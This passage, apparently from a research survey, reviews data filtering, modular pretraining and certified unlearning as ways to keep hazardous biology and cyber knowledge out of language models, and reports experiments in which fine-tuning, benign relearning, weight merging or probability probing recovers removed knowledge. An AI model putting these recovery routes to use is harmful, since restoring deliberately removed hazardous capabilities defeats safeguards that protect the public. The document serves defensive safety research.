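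Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained without medical tokens needed 13 times as much medical text to catch up with the unfiltered model as a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method released with WMDP, did. A model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model. *Deep Ignorance* found a much larger advantage for filtering, but it tested different safeguards on a different subject and measured success differently.

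Filtering depends heavily on the classifier's accuracy. When Rathi and Radford added labelling errors, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by deleting more text, but the model then learned other things less well. They also warn that the trend with model size could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses or a user supplies.

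Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for tendencies. *Deep Ignorance* tested a smaller model whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of its training data. This model was only slightly harder than an unfiltered one to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. The paper suggests that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. Willingness to help with a harmful request doesn't depend on such knowledge.

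### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Another group of methods keeps the sensitive text in the training data but confines what the model learns from it to a part that the developer can later delete. *Gradient Routing* (2024) did this in a model with 0.7 billion weights by directing what the model learned from 20 common virology words into a small set of internal units. After the researchers deleted those units and retrained the model on some virology text, its loss on the WMDP biology papers was still 0.182 higher than before, compared with 0.032 higher on general web text.

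*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, introduced a stricter version. Text labelled as sensitive can change only the reserved part of the model, and the model is trained on some of the other text with that part switched off. Unlabelled sensitive text could in principle change any of the weights, but in practice it mainly affects the reserved part, which already handles similar material.

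They measured this with a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. In one run they left 144 million tokens of Spanish, a fifth of the Spanish text, unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled text. With filtering, every missed document has its full effect on the model. The method could therefore help a great deal when the list of dangerous documents is incomplete, although the models in this experiment had at most 64 million weights.

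In a larger test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. Bringing the model back to the level of an unfiltered one took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It took 85 million tokens for a filter that removed only biology articles, and 13 million for RMU. Confining the knowledge required about 5% more computation than ordinary training.

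Two projects from 2026 design models with removable parts. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* trained a model of 800 million weights with separate modules for virology, cyber security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The aim is for a single training run to produce the equivalent of several models, each trained on differently filtered data. The separation between modules improved with scale.

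*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) uses a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. The method moves hazardous knowledge into certain experts, which the developer deletes before release. To fine-tune the model, the developer puts these experts back, trains the model, and deletes them again, along with any hazardous knowledge that the training added. This left less hazardous knowledge than any other usable method in the comparison. But when the researchers fine-tuned the reduced model directly, its biology score ended 9.6 to 20.2 points higher. Someone who downloads the released model doesn't have the deleted experts and can only fine-tune it directly, so the method mainly protects against the developer's own later training.

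### Going beyond ignorance

A model trained without text on a subject can still learn it later, sometimes from very little text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of a web dataset, measured in tokens, and trained models with up to about a billion weights on the rest. The largest filtered model then needed only about 100,000 tokens from the medical database PubMed, perhaps a dozen full papers, to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

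This is nearly a thousand times less than the 92 million tokens in the Wikipedia experiment, even though the model was larger. One reason is that Glarou and Jaggi chose the fastest training settings for each model, while a single training step in the Wikipedia experiment already used 260,000 biology tokens. The target was also different. A model can probably lower its average loss on PubMed text a good deal by picking up the style of medical papers, without learning much medicine. The token counts are useful for comparing methods within one experiment, but they are a poor guide to how much text someone would need to restore a particular ability.

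Glarou and Jaggi also tried suppressing medical knowledge throughout training. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one gradient ascent step on some of the removed documents. The largest model then needed 2.09 million PubMed tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. In the smallest model, suppression only tripled the number. Performance on general text hardly worsened, but scores on biology questions fell somewhat more than with filtering.

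So some models are harder to teach than one that has never seen the text. But a developer can't get this extra resistance from a tight certificate, because the certificate rules out forgetting more than retraining would.

### What the results say about p

The value of p depends on the test. Suppose a model passes by scoring above 40% on the WMDP biology questions that are hard to guess. *Deep Ignorance* reports scores between 34.0% and 36.8% for models trained with four combinations of strong and weak filtering, so all four would fail, while the unfiltered model would pass with 43.0%. If the four filtered models were independent draws from the same range of models, p could still be as high as 0.53 at 95% confidence. A certificate with ε = 1 would then allow the unlearned model to pass up to 83% of the time.

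That is probably far too pessimistic. The four scores are within three points of one another and all more than three points below the threshold, which suggests that p is small. If p is 0.01, the same certificate limits the corresponding probability for the unlearned model to about 2.7%. For models of this size and a test of recall, certified removal of everything the filter deleted could therefore be a real safeguard. But the strong filter deleted 8.42% of about 410 million pretraining documents, so the forget set would contain roughly 35 million. Retraining is the only existing method that can certify a removal on that scale in a language model.

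If the tester puts the relevant abstract in the prompt, p is high for the same models. A tight certificate would then guarantee that the unlearned model usually passes too. If the tester is allowed to fine-tune the model first, p depends on how much text and computation the tester has, and the experimental results differ widely on how much is enough.

These studies don't establish p for the most capable models, since the largest filtered models they tested have 6.9 billion weights and modest abilities. Encouragingly, filtering worked better as models grew to 1.8 billion weights, but more capable models are also better at inferring information missing from their training data and at learning from the few documents that a filter misses. *Deep Ignorance* noted in 2025 that several leading developers said they filtered harmful text from their training data, but that none had published precise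 details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

Retraining a leading model several times to measure p directly would be very expensive. The modular approach might be cheaper, because deleting different modules from one model approximates several filtered models. Before relying on it, a developer would need to check at a smaller scale that the approximation gives the same pass rates as retraining.

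## What happens to the certificate when someone fine-tunes the model

Fine-tuning an unlearned model does not normally weaken its certificate, even if the fine-tuning data includes the documents the developer removed. But the certificate guarantees only that the unlearned model will relearn about as slowly as the reference model. If the reference model can learn the dangerous material in an afternoon, a tightly certified model very probably can too.

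### The bound after fine-tuning

Suppose someone downloads a model, trains it for N steps on a dataset G, and then gives it a hazard test. The training and the test together form one procedure that takes in a set of weights and returns a pass or a fail, so they count as post-processing. Let p(N) be the probability that the reference model passes after N steps on G, and q(N) the probability that the unlearned model does. Then

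q(N) ≤ e^ε · p(N) + δ

The corresponding limit on the probability of failure also carries over. Neither ε nor δ depends on N or on what is in G. As before, the comparison is fair only if both models get the same training data and settings.

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) introduced a general version of this idea in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*. They called anything an attacker computes from a model's weights a "readout function". They proved that the results of a readout function are never easier to tell apart than the weights themselves. Their proof uses a different measure of closeness from ε and δ. Hsu and colleagues list the time a model takes to relearn the forget set as an example of a readout function.

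Researchers who build certified methods already depend on the certificate surviving fine-tuning. Koloskova and colleagues, like Dolgova and Stich, follow their noisy steps with ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set, which adds no noise. If fine-tuning voided the certificate, their finished models would not have one.

*A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024) expresses the guarantee as a limit on how well any attacker can tell certified models from retrained ones. When δ is negligible, p(N) and q(N) can differ by at most 46 percentage points at ε = 1 and 5 points at ε = 0.1, however long the fine-tuning lasts.

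G can contain the forget set. The certificate's probabilities come only from the randomness of training and unlearning, so the attacker may know every document in the training data, including the forget set. The certificate hides only whether a given model came from unlearning or from the reference procedure, and giving both models the same documents does not reveal that.

After such fine-tuning, however, the inequality compares two models that have both just been trained on the forget set, and p(N) may be close to 1. If a company erased a customer's records from a model and then trained it on them again, the inequality would still hold, but the customer could reasonably object.

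Attackers can also fine-tune the same released model many times and keep the best result. Suppose a single run succeeds 5% of the time, averaged over reference models. If every reference model has a 5% chance on each run, at least one of 50 runs will succeed about 92% of the time. If 5% of reference models always relearn and the rest never do, 50 runs are no better than one. The certificate covers both situations, but p has to be the probability that at least one of the attacker's runs succeeds.

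### Relearning cost

A model's relearning threshold at success rate r is the smallest number of fine-tuning steps, N, for which the model has at least probability r of passing the hazard test at step N or earlier. Counting earlier passes means the probability can't fall as N grows, and it allows for an attacker who stops at the best moment. Researchers can measure the threshold in tokens of training data instead of steps. Either way, it depends on the test, the data and the training settings.

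If the unlearned model reaches success rate r at step N, the certificate implies that the reference model has by then reached at least

r′ = max(e^(−ε)(r − δ), 1 − e^ε(1 − r) − δ)

The certificate therefore guarantees that the unlearned model needs at least as much fine-tuning to reach success rate r as the reference model needs to reach r′. To find this minimum, the developer has to look at the reference model's success rate r′, which is lower than r because of ε and δ.

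The table shows an example with invented success rates for the reference model. The other two columns give the range that a certificate with δ = 10^−5 allows for the unlearned model.

| Steps on G | Reference model | Unlearned model, ε = 0.1 | Unlearned model, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.09% to 0.11% | 0.04% to 0.27% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.9% to 1.1% | 0.4% to 2.7% |
| 300 | 5% | 4.5% to 5.5% | 1.8% to 13.6% |
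| 1,000 | 30% | 27.1% to 33.2% | 11.0% to 74.2% |
| 3,000 | 80% | 77.9% to 81.9% | 45.6% to 92.6% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 98.9% to 99.1% | 97.3% to 99.6% |

Among the step counts in the table, 3,000 is the first at which the reference model has an even chance of passing. With ε = 0.1, the same must be true of the unlearned model. With ε = 1, the unlearned model can't have an even chance at 300 steps but might at 1,000, so it could need as few as a third of the steps the reference model needs.

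The certificate guarantees more against an attacker who needs to be nearly sure of success. With ε = 1, the unlearned model can pass 95% of the time only after as many steps as the reference model needs to pass at least 86.4% of the time. In the table, that takes 10,000 steps, the same number the reference model needs to reach 95%.

A certificate guarantees no resistance to fine-tuning above this floor, and it also limits how much resistance the model can have. With ε = 1, the unlearned model must pass the test at least 97.3% of the time by 10,000 steps. If the reference model learns the capability in 3,000 steps, a certificate can't give a developer a model that still lacks the capability after a million.

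The floor does rule out the rapid relearning seen in some methods without a certificate. *UnAct* (2026) reports a test in which image classifiers that had each lost one category were fine-tuned with five images of that category in each step, mixed with images from the retain set. After five steps, accuracy on the lost category, averaged over five categories, had returned to 87.3% for the paper's own method and 33.6% for Selective Synaptic Dampening, but was 0.0% for a retrained model. If these averages held over many runs, a certificate with a small δ would need an ε above about 7 for the first method and above about 6 for the second, even if the 0.0% was rounded down from just under 0.05%. A relearning test can therefore expose a false certificate if the tester has enough retrained models for comparison.

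Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, instead measure relearning by adding up, over all its steps, the gap between the model's loss on the forget set and the lowest loss it could reach. A larger total is supposed to mean slower relearning, but a model that starts with a very high loss can also get a large total while recovering quickly. For convex losses, they prove an upper limit on this total. Their lower limit is zero, so the theorem limits how resistant a model could be but doesn't guarantee any resistance.

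Fine-tuning does not void a valid certificate, because any tendency of the unlearned model to recover the knowledge faster than a reference model has to fit within ε and δ. Warnings about fine-tuning often come from experiments on methods that do not meet the formal definition. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives (ε, δ)-indistinguishability as the aim of unlearning, then warns that later fine-tuning may reactivate memorised knowledge. That danger is real when an unlearning method has only suppressed the knowledge.

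A certificate also doesn't prevent relearning. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that the standard definition requires removing only the additional knowledge that came from training on the forget set. A certified model therefore loses the head start that its original training would have given it in fine-tuning, but it can still learn the material, just as the reference model can after training without the forget set.

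### Where the fine-tuning data comes from

Most people who fine-tune a model have no interest in weapons and train it on data such as a company's customer-service transcripts. Such data should teach a reference model almost nothing hazardous, so p(N) stays near its starting value and a tight certificate keeps q(N) there too. This matters because fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments. A certified model might still have some dangerous knowledge, but harmless training could not uncover a large amount of hidden knowledge that reference models lack.

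Fine-tuning on related but harmless data, such as a virology textbook, is harder to judge. A reference model may learn enough from the textbook to answer more hazard questions, and the certificate allows the unlearned model to improve by a similar amount. To show that the certificate is false, an auditor would have to fine-tune both the unlearned model and reference models on the textbook and find that the unlearned model's score rises much more than theirs, not just that it rises.

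An attacker may instead fine-tune on hazardous documents, perhaps including the forget set itself. The bound still holds, and relearning the material takes roughly as much training as teaching it to a model that has never seen it. This can be a real obstacle, since the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology papers fairly well. But the estimate for the reference model has to be based on the best available attack, including tricks such as rewriting the weights so that they change faster in training.

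The certificate still holds if the attacker chooses these documents after studying the released model, because a choice based on the model's weights is also post-processing. It also holds if the attacker has the documents written by another company's model that has trained on the same dangerous papers. That model's training used separate random choices, so its text reveals nothing about the random draw behind the unlearned model. The text may well be good teaching material, but it would teach a reference model too.

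Data that the original model generated before the removal, however, can carry information about that random draw. The certificate compares the unlearned model with the reference model for an observer who sees only one of them. It does not generally cover an observer who also has the original model's output.

In an artificial example of how badly this can go wrong, a training method stores a long string of random bits in the model. The unlearning step uses those bits to scramble the hazardous knowledge, then keeps only the scrambled version. Reference models, which are trained without the forget set, have fresh random bits in the same place. To anyone who lacks the original bits, the scrambled knowledge is also perfectly random, so the two distributions are identical and ε and δ are both zero. But if the original model once printed its random bits in a conversation, anyone with the transcript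 can unscramble the knowledge in the unlearned model. They would get nothing from a reference model, and the transcript itself contains no hazardous information.

No real method works like this, but some rely on keeping the original random draw secret. Guo and colleagues' method for linear classifiers adds a random tilt to the training loss, which is meant to hide the removed examples. Training ends where the slope of the tilted loss is zero, so someone with the original weights and the training data can calculate the tilt.

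Methods that add fresh noise at the time of removal can do better. The main proof by Koloskova and colleagues covers every starting model, including one the attacker knows exactly, as long as the new noise remains secret. Their certificate therefore survives fine-tuning on the original model's output, provided the reference model is trained on the same output. If that output contains the hazardous material, p(N) may still be high.

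Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, found a similar division when people choose what to delete after seeing what a model reveals. Methods that draw all their randomness after the request keep their guarantees, while those that rely on randomness from the original training generally don't. Using SISA, a method that retrains on partitioned data, they showed that the guarantees can actually fail, not just that their proofs no longer apply. They address this by applying differential privacy to the random bits used in training, so that whatever the developer publishes reveals little about those bits. The same approach could in principle protect a certificate against text from the original model, if the developer had served the model with this protection from the beginning.

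### The price of covering every original model

*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) proves that if an unlearning method's certificate holds for any original model, the method can make almost no use of that model. Unlike Dolgova and Stich's argument that such methods can't be both useful and much faster than retraining, this proof doesn't depend on counting training steps, and it works for any measure of indistinguishability.

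The proof uses a training algorithm that returns a blank model if the data contains one particular marker document and otherwise behaves normally. An unlearning method that works for every training algorithm must work for this one.

Suppose an unlearning method starts from a trained model and removes the forget set from a dataset without the marker. In a second case, the dataset includes the marker, and the method starts from a blank model and removes both the marker and the forget set. The retain set is the same in both cases, so both results must be indistinguishable from the same reference model, and therefore nearly indistinguishable from each other. Starting from the trained model makes almost no difference, which is why the paper calls such methods "re-training in disguise".

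This is partly reassuring for a developer worried about relearning, because a model that depends so little on the original has kept almost nothing that someone could unlock with an old transcript. But it also means that the developer has either used about as much compute as retraining would take or ended up with a worse model. Certificates that make real use of the original model have to rely on assumptions about how it was trained, and the developer then needs to check whether those include the assumption that its random draw is secret.

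### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher is a certified unlearned model and the student starts from random weights, the student inherits the certificate. The comparison is then with a student distilled in the same way from a reference model. If the teacher is the original model, the student may learn the hazardous material from it.

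A guarantee about a model's outputs does not cover fine-tuning, even though a certificate for its weights covers distillation. *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning* (2026) bounds the difference between an unlearned classifier's predictions and those of a retrained one. Further processing of the predictions can't increase that difference, so the bound also limits what an attacker can learn from predictions alone. Fine-tuning starts from the weights, which could differ from a retrained model's in ways the predictions don't show.

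Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a small language model can closely match the outputs of a model never trained on a skill, yet relearn that skill much faster. In one experiment, they trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, where Korean was the ability to remove. They trained a reference model on the English alone, then fine-tuned the bilingual model to imitate it on both languages until their outputs almost matched. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, the bilingual model relearned it much faster. An experiment with multiplication and division as the skills to remove gave the same result.

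The researchers also trained a student with fresh random weights to imitate the reference model. Its outputs matched the reference model's about as well as the other student's did, but it learned the forgotten skills about as slowly as the reference model. The two students behaved nearly the same, and the important difference was their starting weights.

Post-processing helps explain this. The fresh student's weights depend only on the teacher's outputs and new random choices, so if those outputs had an (ε, δ) certificate, the student's weights would have one too. This reasoning does not apply to the bilingual model because it started the process with its old weights.

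Lee and colleagues did not prove a certificate, and a close match between outputs is not enough to provide one, because a difference too small to notice on any one token can add up over all the text used for distillation. Training a fresh student also takes far more computation than a short fine-tuning run. Still, the result suggests that a developer who plans to distil a model anyway should remove the unwanted knowledge first.

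### Old weights, adapters and saved checkpoints

Merging combines the weights of two models, usually by averaging them. Write W for the original model's weights and X for the unlearned model's. A merged model has the weights

(1 − a)·X + a·W

where a is between 0 and 1. At a = 1, this is the original model with nothing removed. Merging with W is not post-processing of X alone, so the general proof doesn't apply. An attacker who has W, perhaps from an earlier public release, hardly needs X in any case.

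A developer could make the same mistake by accident. Companies often specialise a model by training an adapter, a small set of additional weights. An adapter trained on the original model depends on that model's weights and may carry traces of the forget set, so the general proof does not cover the unlearned model with this adapter attached. A certificate based on fresh noise could still cover the combination, but the developer would have to measure p on reference models fitted with the same adapter. Training a new adapter on the unlearned model avoids the problem.

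Copies saved during unlearning carry a similar risk when only the published model is certified. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes methods that start the next removal from the unpublished version, which usually contains less noise. If a developer also fine-tunes that version for a new product and releases the result, the published model's certificate does not cover the product.

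Many training algorithms also store running averages of past gradients alongside the weights. In the original run, gradients from the forget set contributed to these averages, so reusing them after unlearning could restore some of the forget set's influence. Chourasia and Shah argue that a deletion method should keep no secret state that deleted records may have affected. This requirement is stricter than the standard certificate's, but it would rule out these mistakes. At the least, any later training should start from the certified weights, with newly initialised averages.

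### Compression

Developers and users often compress models to make them cheaper to run. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits, and pruning sets some weights to zero. Both are functions of the weights, so a certificate still holds after either one, with the same ε and δ.

Quantisation, which compresses a model by rounding its weights, can undo unlearning that has no certificate. If the unlearning step changed a weight from 0.413 to 0.409, rounding to the nearest 0.05 turns both values into 0.40, and the change disappears. When this happens to most of the weights, the quantised model is nearly the same as a quantised copy of the original. Qian and colleagues tested practical unlearning methods against both fine-tuning and quantisation and found that fine-tuning caused worse leakage.

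If a certificate is valid, compression can't restore the hazardous knowledge unless compressed reference models have it too. Suppose the unlearned model nearly always passed a test of hazardous knowledge after rounding, while rounded reference models nearly always failed it. The two sets of weights would then have been easy to tell apart before compression, so any certificate with small ε and δ would have been false.

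The developer should measure p on compressed reference models, since compression may itself change how often a model passes. Some compression methods choose their rounding scales by running sample text through the model. Those scales should be calculated from the unlearned model, because scales calculated from the original model would depend on the original model's weights.

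## Relearning experiments on methods that carry no certificate

The methods that developers use on language models, such as RMU and NPO, have no certificate to rule out fast relearning, and a little fine-tuning often restores most of what they removed. Retrained models recovered much less after the same fine-tuning, so the unlearned models must still have held the knowledge in their weights.

### Recovering some facts by training on others

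If someone fine-tunes an unlearned model on hazardous text and it then answers hazardous questions, the fine-tuning may have taught it the answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to avoid this problem. They collected facts that are nearly independent, so knowing some of them barely helps in guessing the others. After unlearning all of them, they fine-tuned the model on 628 and tested it on the other 157.

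They ran this test on Llama 3 8B with three sets of facts from its original training: the dates of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on other text, and training on wrong answers. To measure recovery, they divided the unlearned model's accuracy on the 157 facts by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. The result was above 88% for every method. Accuracy on the dates still recovered when they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%.

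The 88% slightly overstates how much knowledge came back because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a model with no knowledge would score about 25% by guessing, a "recovery" of about 42%. A recovery of 88% would then mean a score of about 53%, or roughly 79% of the original model's advantage over chance, which is still most of the knowledge.

Results differed when Deeb and Roger used fine-tuning to teach the model the birthdays of invented people and then unlearned them. Recovery stayed high for RMU but was below 35%, close to chance, for the other two methods. They suspect that fine-tuning changes a model more superficially than its original training does. Tests on invented facts may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for virology.

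*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment published in 2024 in which Shengyuan Hu and others made a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel and then fine-tuned it on general descriptions of the characters. The model reproduced the passage, although the descriptions didn't contain it. Also in 2024, Jakub Łucki and others found that a small amount of fine-tuning could restore removed knowledge even when the data was on an unrelated topic. Researchers call this benign relearning, because the fine-tuning data doesn't include the removed material.

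### Image classifiers and their retrained counterparts

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers small enough to retrain without the forget set, because nobody can list all the documents behind a language model's hazardous knowledge. They fine-tuned the unlearned and retrained classifiers in the same way and compared them. A certificate is also about how an unlearned model compares with a retrained one.

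In the main experiment, the forget set was 500 atypical photographs of airplanes from CIFAR-10. Classifiers tend to get such photographs wrong unless they have trained on them. When the forget set was typical or random photographs, the retrained classifier got nearly all of them right, so there was almost nothing to unlearn. After unlearning, the researchers fine-tuned each classifier for ten epochs on the retain set alone. They also ran the test on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs.

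| Dataset and method | Forget-set accuracy before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on retained data |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: retrained without the forget set | just under 50% | almost unchanged |
| CIFAR-10: SCRUB, circuit breaking or random relabelling | about 50% | nearly 100% |
| CIFAR-10: weight decay | 41.8% | 66.1% |
| CIFAR-10: weight distortion | 45.8% | 58.6% |
| Imagenette: retrained without the forget set | 67.5% | 63.5% |
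| Imagenette: SCRUB | 85.7% | 93.4% |
| Imagenette: weight distortion | 74.0% | 78.9% |

SCRUB trains the classifier to disagree with the original model on the forget set and agree with it elsewhere. Random relabelling trains the classifier on the photographs in the forget set with random labels. Weight decay continues training on the retain set while shrinking the weights. Weight distortion adds random noise to every weight, then trains on the retain set.

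Before fine-tuning, the CIFAR-10 classifiers in the second row were about as inaccurate on the forgotten photographs as the retrained classifier. Afterwards they classified nearly all of them correctly, while the retrained classifier's accuracy hardly changed. The unlearned classifiers can't have learned to classify the forgotten photographs from the retained ones, or the retrained classifier would have learned to as well.

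No useful certificate could hold for these methods. Suppose that, over many runs, retrained classifiers averaged 50% accuracy after fine-tuning and unlearned ones averaged 99%. With a negligible δ, ε would have to be at least 3.9. ε would have to be even larger if almost every unlearned classifier and almost no retrained one scored above 80%.

The developers of these methods never proved a certificate for them, however, so the results aren't evidence against certified unlearning. The jump from 50% to nearly 100% shows suppression rather than removal, and a valid certificate with small ε and δ would have ruled out such a jump.

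Siddiqui and colleagues ran each experiment only once because the differences were so large. One retrained classifier is normally weak evidence of how retrained classifiers behave in general. But the contrast appeared again with atypical photographs from all ten categories, with CIFAR-100 and with a larger network, so variation between runs is an unlikely explanation. The Imagenette result is less striking because SCRUB was already 18 points above the retrained classifier before fine-tuning, and a simple accuracy check would have caught the problem. The percentages are also consistent with a test set of only 77 photographs.

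Two other common checks missed the hidden knowledge, so a model can pass both and still relearn it almost immediately. On CIFAR-10, a membership inference attack was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB and 52.2% for the retrained classifier, while random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Quantisation, which can undo unlearning in language models, didn't restore the forgotten photographs.

Weight distortion resisted relearning much better, and it resembles the certified methods that add noise and then train on the retain set. But its noise has a standard deviation of only 0.02, while output perturbation, the simplest certified method of this kind, needed about 194 in the earlier example. The comparison is rough, because the right clipping radius depends on the network, but a proof would clearly need far more noise. Weight distortion also lowered accuracy to 89.6% on new photographs after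 the final fine-tuning, compared with 92.8% for the classifier treated with weight decay. The methods that resisted relearning best generally had the lowest accuracy on new photographs.

### Newer results on language models

Yoon and colleagues made a similar comparison for a language model. They started with a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on all of TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They used gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB to make the model unlearn ten authors, and then fine-tuned it on one of two harmless sets of questions. One set had other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other had questions about the full names of different authors. Finally, they tested whether the model could again give the forgotten authors' full names.

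For all three methods, fine-tuning on questions with the same phrasing restored more names than fine-tuning on questions about the same people. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about the same people restored no names, while the similarly phrased ones restored some within a few updates. A model that had learned only the other 190 authors scored 0% throughout the same fine-tuning with either set of questions.

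That control matters because a model could have learned the answers from the fine-tuning data. Some of the questions in that data about the forgotten authors give both a name and a birthplace, and the test asks for the name of the author born in that place. The retrained model never learned the answers this way, so the recovered names almost certainly came from the unlearned models' weights. The experiment covers only ten authors, but it shows that facts learned by fine-tuning can also come back, whereas the birthdays in two of Deeb and Roger's three tests did not.

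Results from an earlier benchmark, BLUR, had suggested that fine-tuning restores more knowledge when the training data is closer in topic to the removed material. Yoon and colleagues noticed that BLUR's datasets differed in size, so models trained on the larger ones had received more updates. When they gave each dataset the same number of updates and recorded the best result, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, meaningless filler text worked about as well as text about Harry Potter. A company that screens customers' fine-tuning data for dangerous topics could therefore miss data that undoes its unlearning.

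Some newer methods hold up better. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, applied Deeb and Roger's test to Llama 3.1 8B. These are some of their results on the WMDP cyber security questions:

| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | not applicable | 65.1% |
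| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

MLP Breaking trains parts of the network to give outputs unrelated to their original ones on the forget set. CIR is an earlier technique that filters the weight updates, and MCU is the new technique. Both avoid the few patterns that account for most of the variation in the model's internal signals. Most of the improvement came from CIR, which lowered the score after relearning by 18.6 points, and adding MCU lowered it by another 5.6 points. Adding MCU to RMU without CIR made almost no difference (53.9%).

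It isn't clear how close 31.6% is to complete removal, because the table doesn't include a model that never learned the material. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, a model that had never seen the invented birthdays reached 31.2% after the same kind of fine-tuning. The questions were different, but the comparison suggests that MLP Breaking with both additions may have removed most of what this test can detect. Another kind of fine-tuning might still recover more.

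McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, take a few carefully calculated steps away from the forget set:

θ′ = θ + ηG⁻¹g

Here θ is the current set of weights, θ′ the new one and η the step size. The gradient g is the direction that most quickly makes the forget set less probable, and G describes how strongly each change to the weights would affect outputs on other text. Multiplying by G⁻¹ favours changes that make the forget set less probable with little effect on those other outputs. The formula resembles the Newton step that Guo and colleagues used to certify removal from linear classifiers. For neural networks, McKinney and colleagues don't know how large the approximation error is, and they offer no formal guarantee.

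Fine-tuning on various datasets weakened the unlearning, but the developer can save the original unlearning update and reapply it after fine-tuning, which often restores the effect with little compute. This could help a company that sells fine-tuning, but it gives no protection once someone has downloaded the weights.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that knowledge removed with a method called JensUn++ did not return in tests of benign relearning. This is encouraging evidence about customers who fine-tune a model for ordinary purposes, but weaker evidence about an attacker who has some of the removed material.

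Removed information can sometimes be recovered without fine-tuning. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) taught a model the personal details of 400 invented people, then used a form of gradient ascent to remove some of them. When asked directly for a forgotten postcode, the model usually produced nonsense. But the researchers recovered up to 97% of the forgotten postcodes by examining the probabilities the model gave to possible answers. Guessing can't explain this, because the format allows more than 17 million codes. A model that had never seen the correct code would not be expected to treat it differently from the others.

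### Why removed knowledge comes back so quickly

The simplest explanation is that unlearning often leaves the knowledge intact and trains the model not to use it. The idea that lost performance need not mean lost knowledge goes back to nineteenth-century memory research, according to *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026). The paper also notes that by the 1980s researchers had found that a neural network could recover associations it had apparently forgotten when it was trained on unrelated ones.

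To be sure that the knowledge would survive unlearning, Deeb and Roger taught a model the invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% of them right. They then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, but their relearning test quickly brought it back to 83%. This shows that a model can relearn quickly when the knowledge is intact, though it doesn't prove that ordinary unlearning works the same way.

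Siddiqui and colleagues found that SCRUB, circuit breaking and random relabelling moved the weights only a short distance from the original classifier, and that these methods were the most vulnerable to relearning. They also mixed the original classifier's weights with those of each altered classifier in varying proportions. Mixtures with the retrained classifier performed badly, but mixtures with the SCRUB classifier performed well at every proportion. SCRUB had apparently made a small adjustment to the original solution, which further training on the retained photographs could easily undo.

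A large distance from the original weights suggests removal but doesn't prove it. A large change to the weights may damage a model without removing the knowledge, and rearranging a model's internal units can move its weights far from the original without changing what it can do. Better evidence is that methods designed to move the weights a long way usually resisted relearning. A method designed to make mixtures with the original model perform badly was less effective on CIFAR-10, so a bad mixture isn't a reliable sign of removal either.

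A network can also suppress a capability first and lose it later. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes networks trained on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned without some of its rules. The networks soon stopped using the deleted rules, but lost their internal representations of them much later. Between these two points, they relearned most levels of the grammar faster than a network with random weights did. After the representations were gone, they relearned only the highest level faster than the random network.

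A second explanation is that the unlearned weights may sit in a sharp minimum, a region of low loss so narrow that a small change in almost any direction brings the knowledge back. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) tries to prevent this by training the model so that its loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

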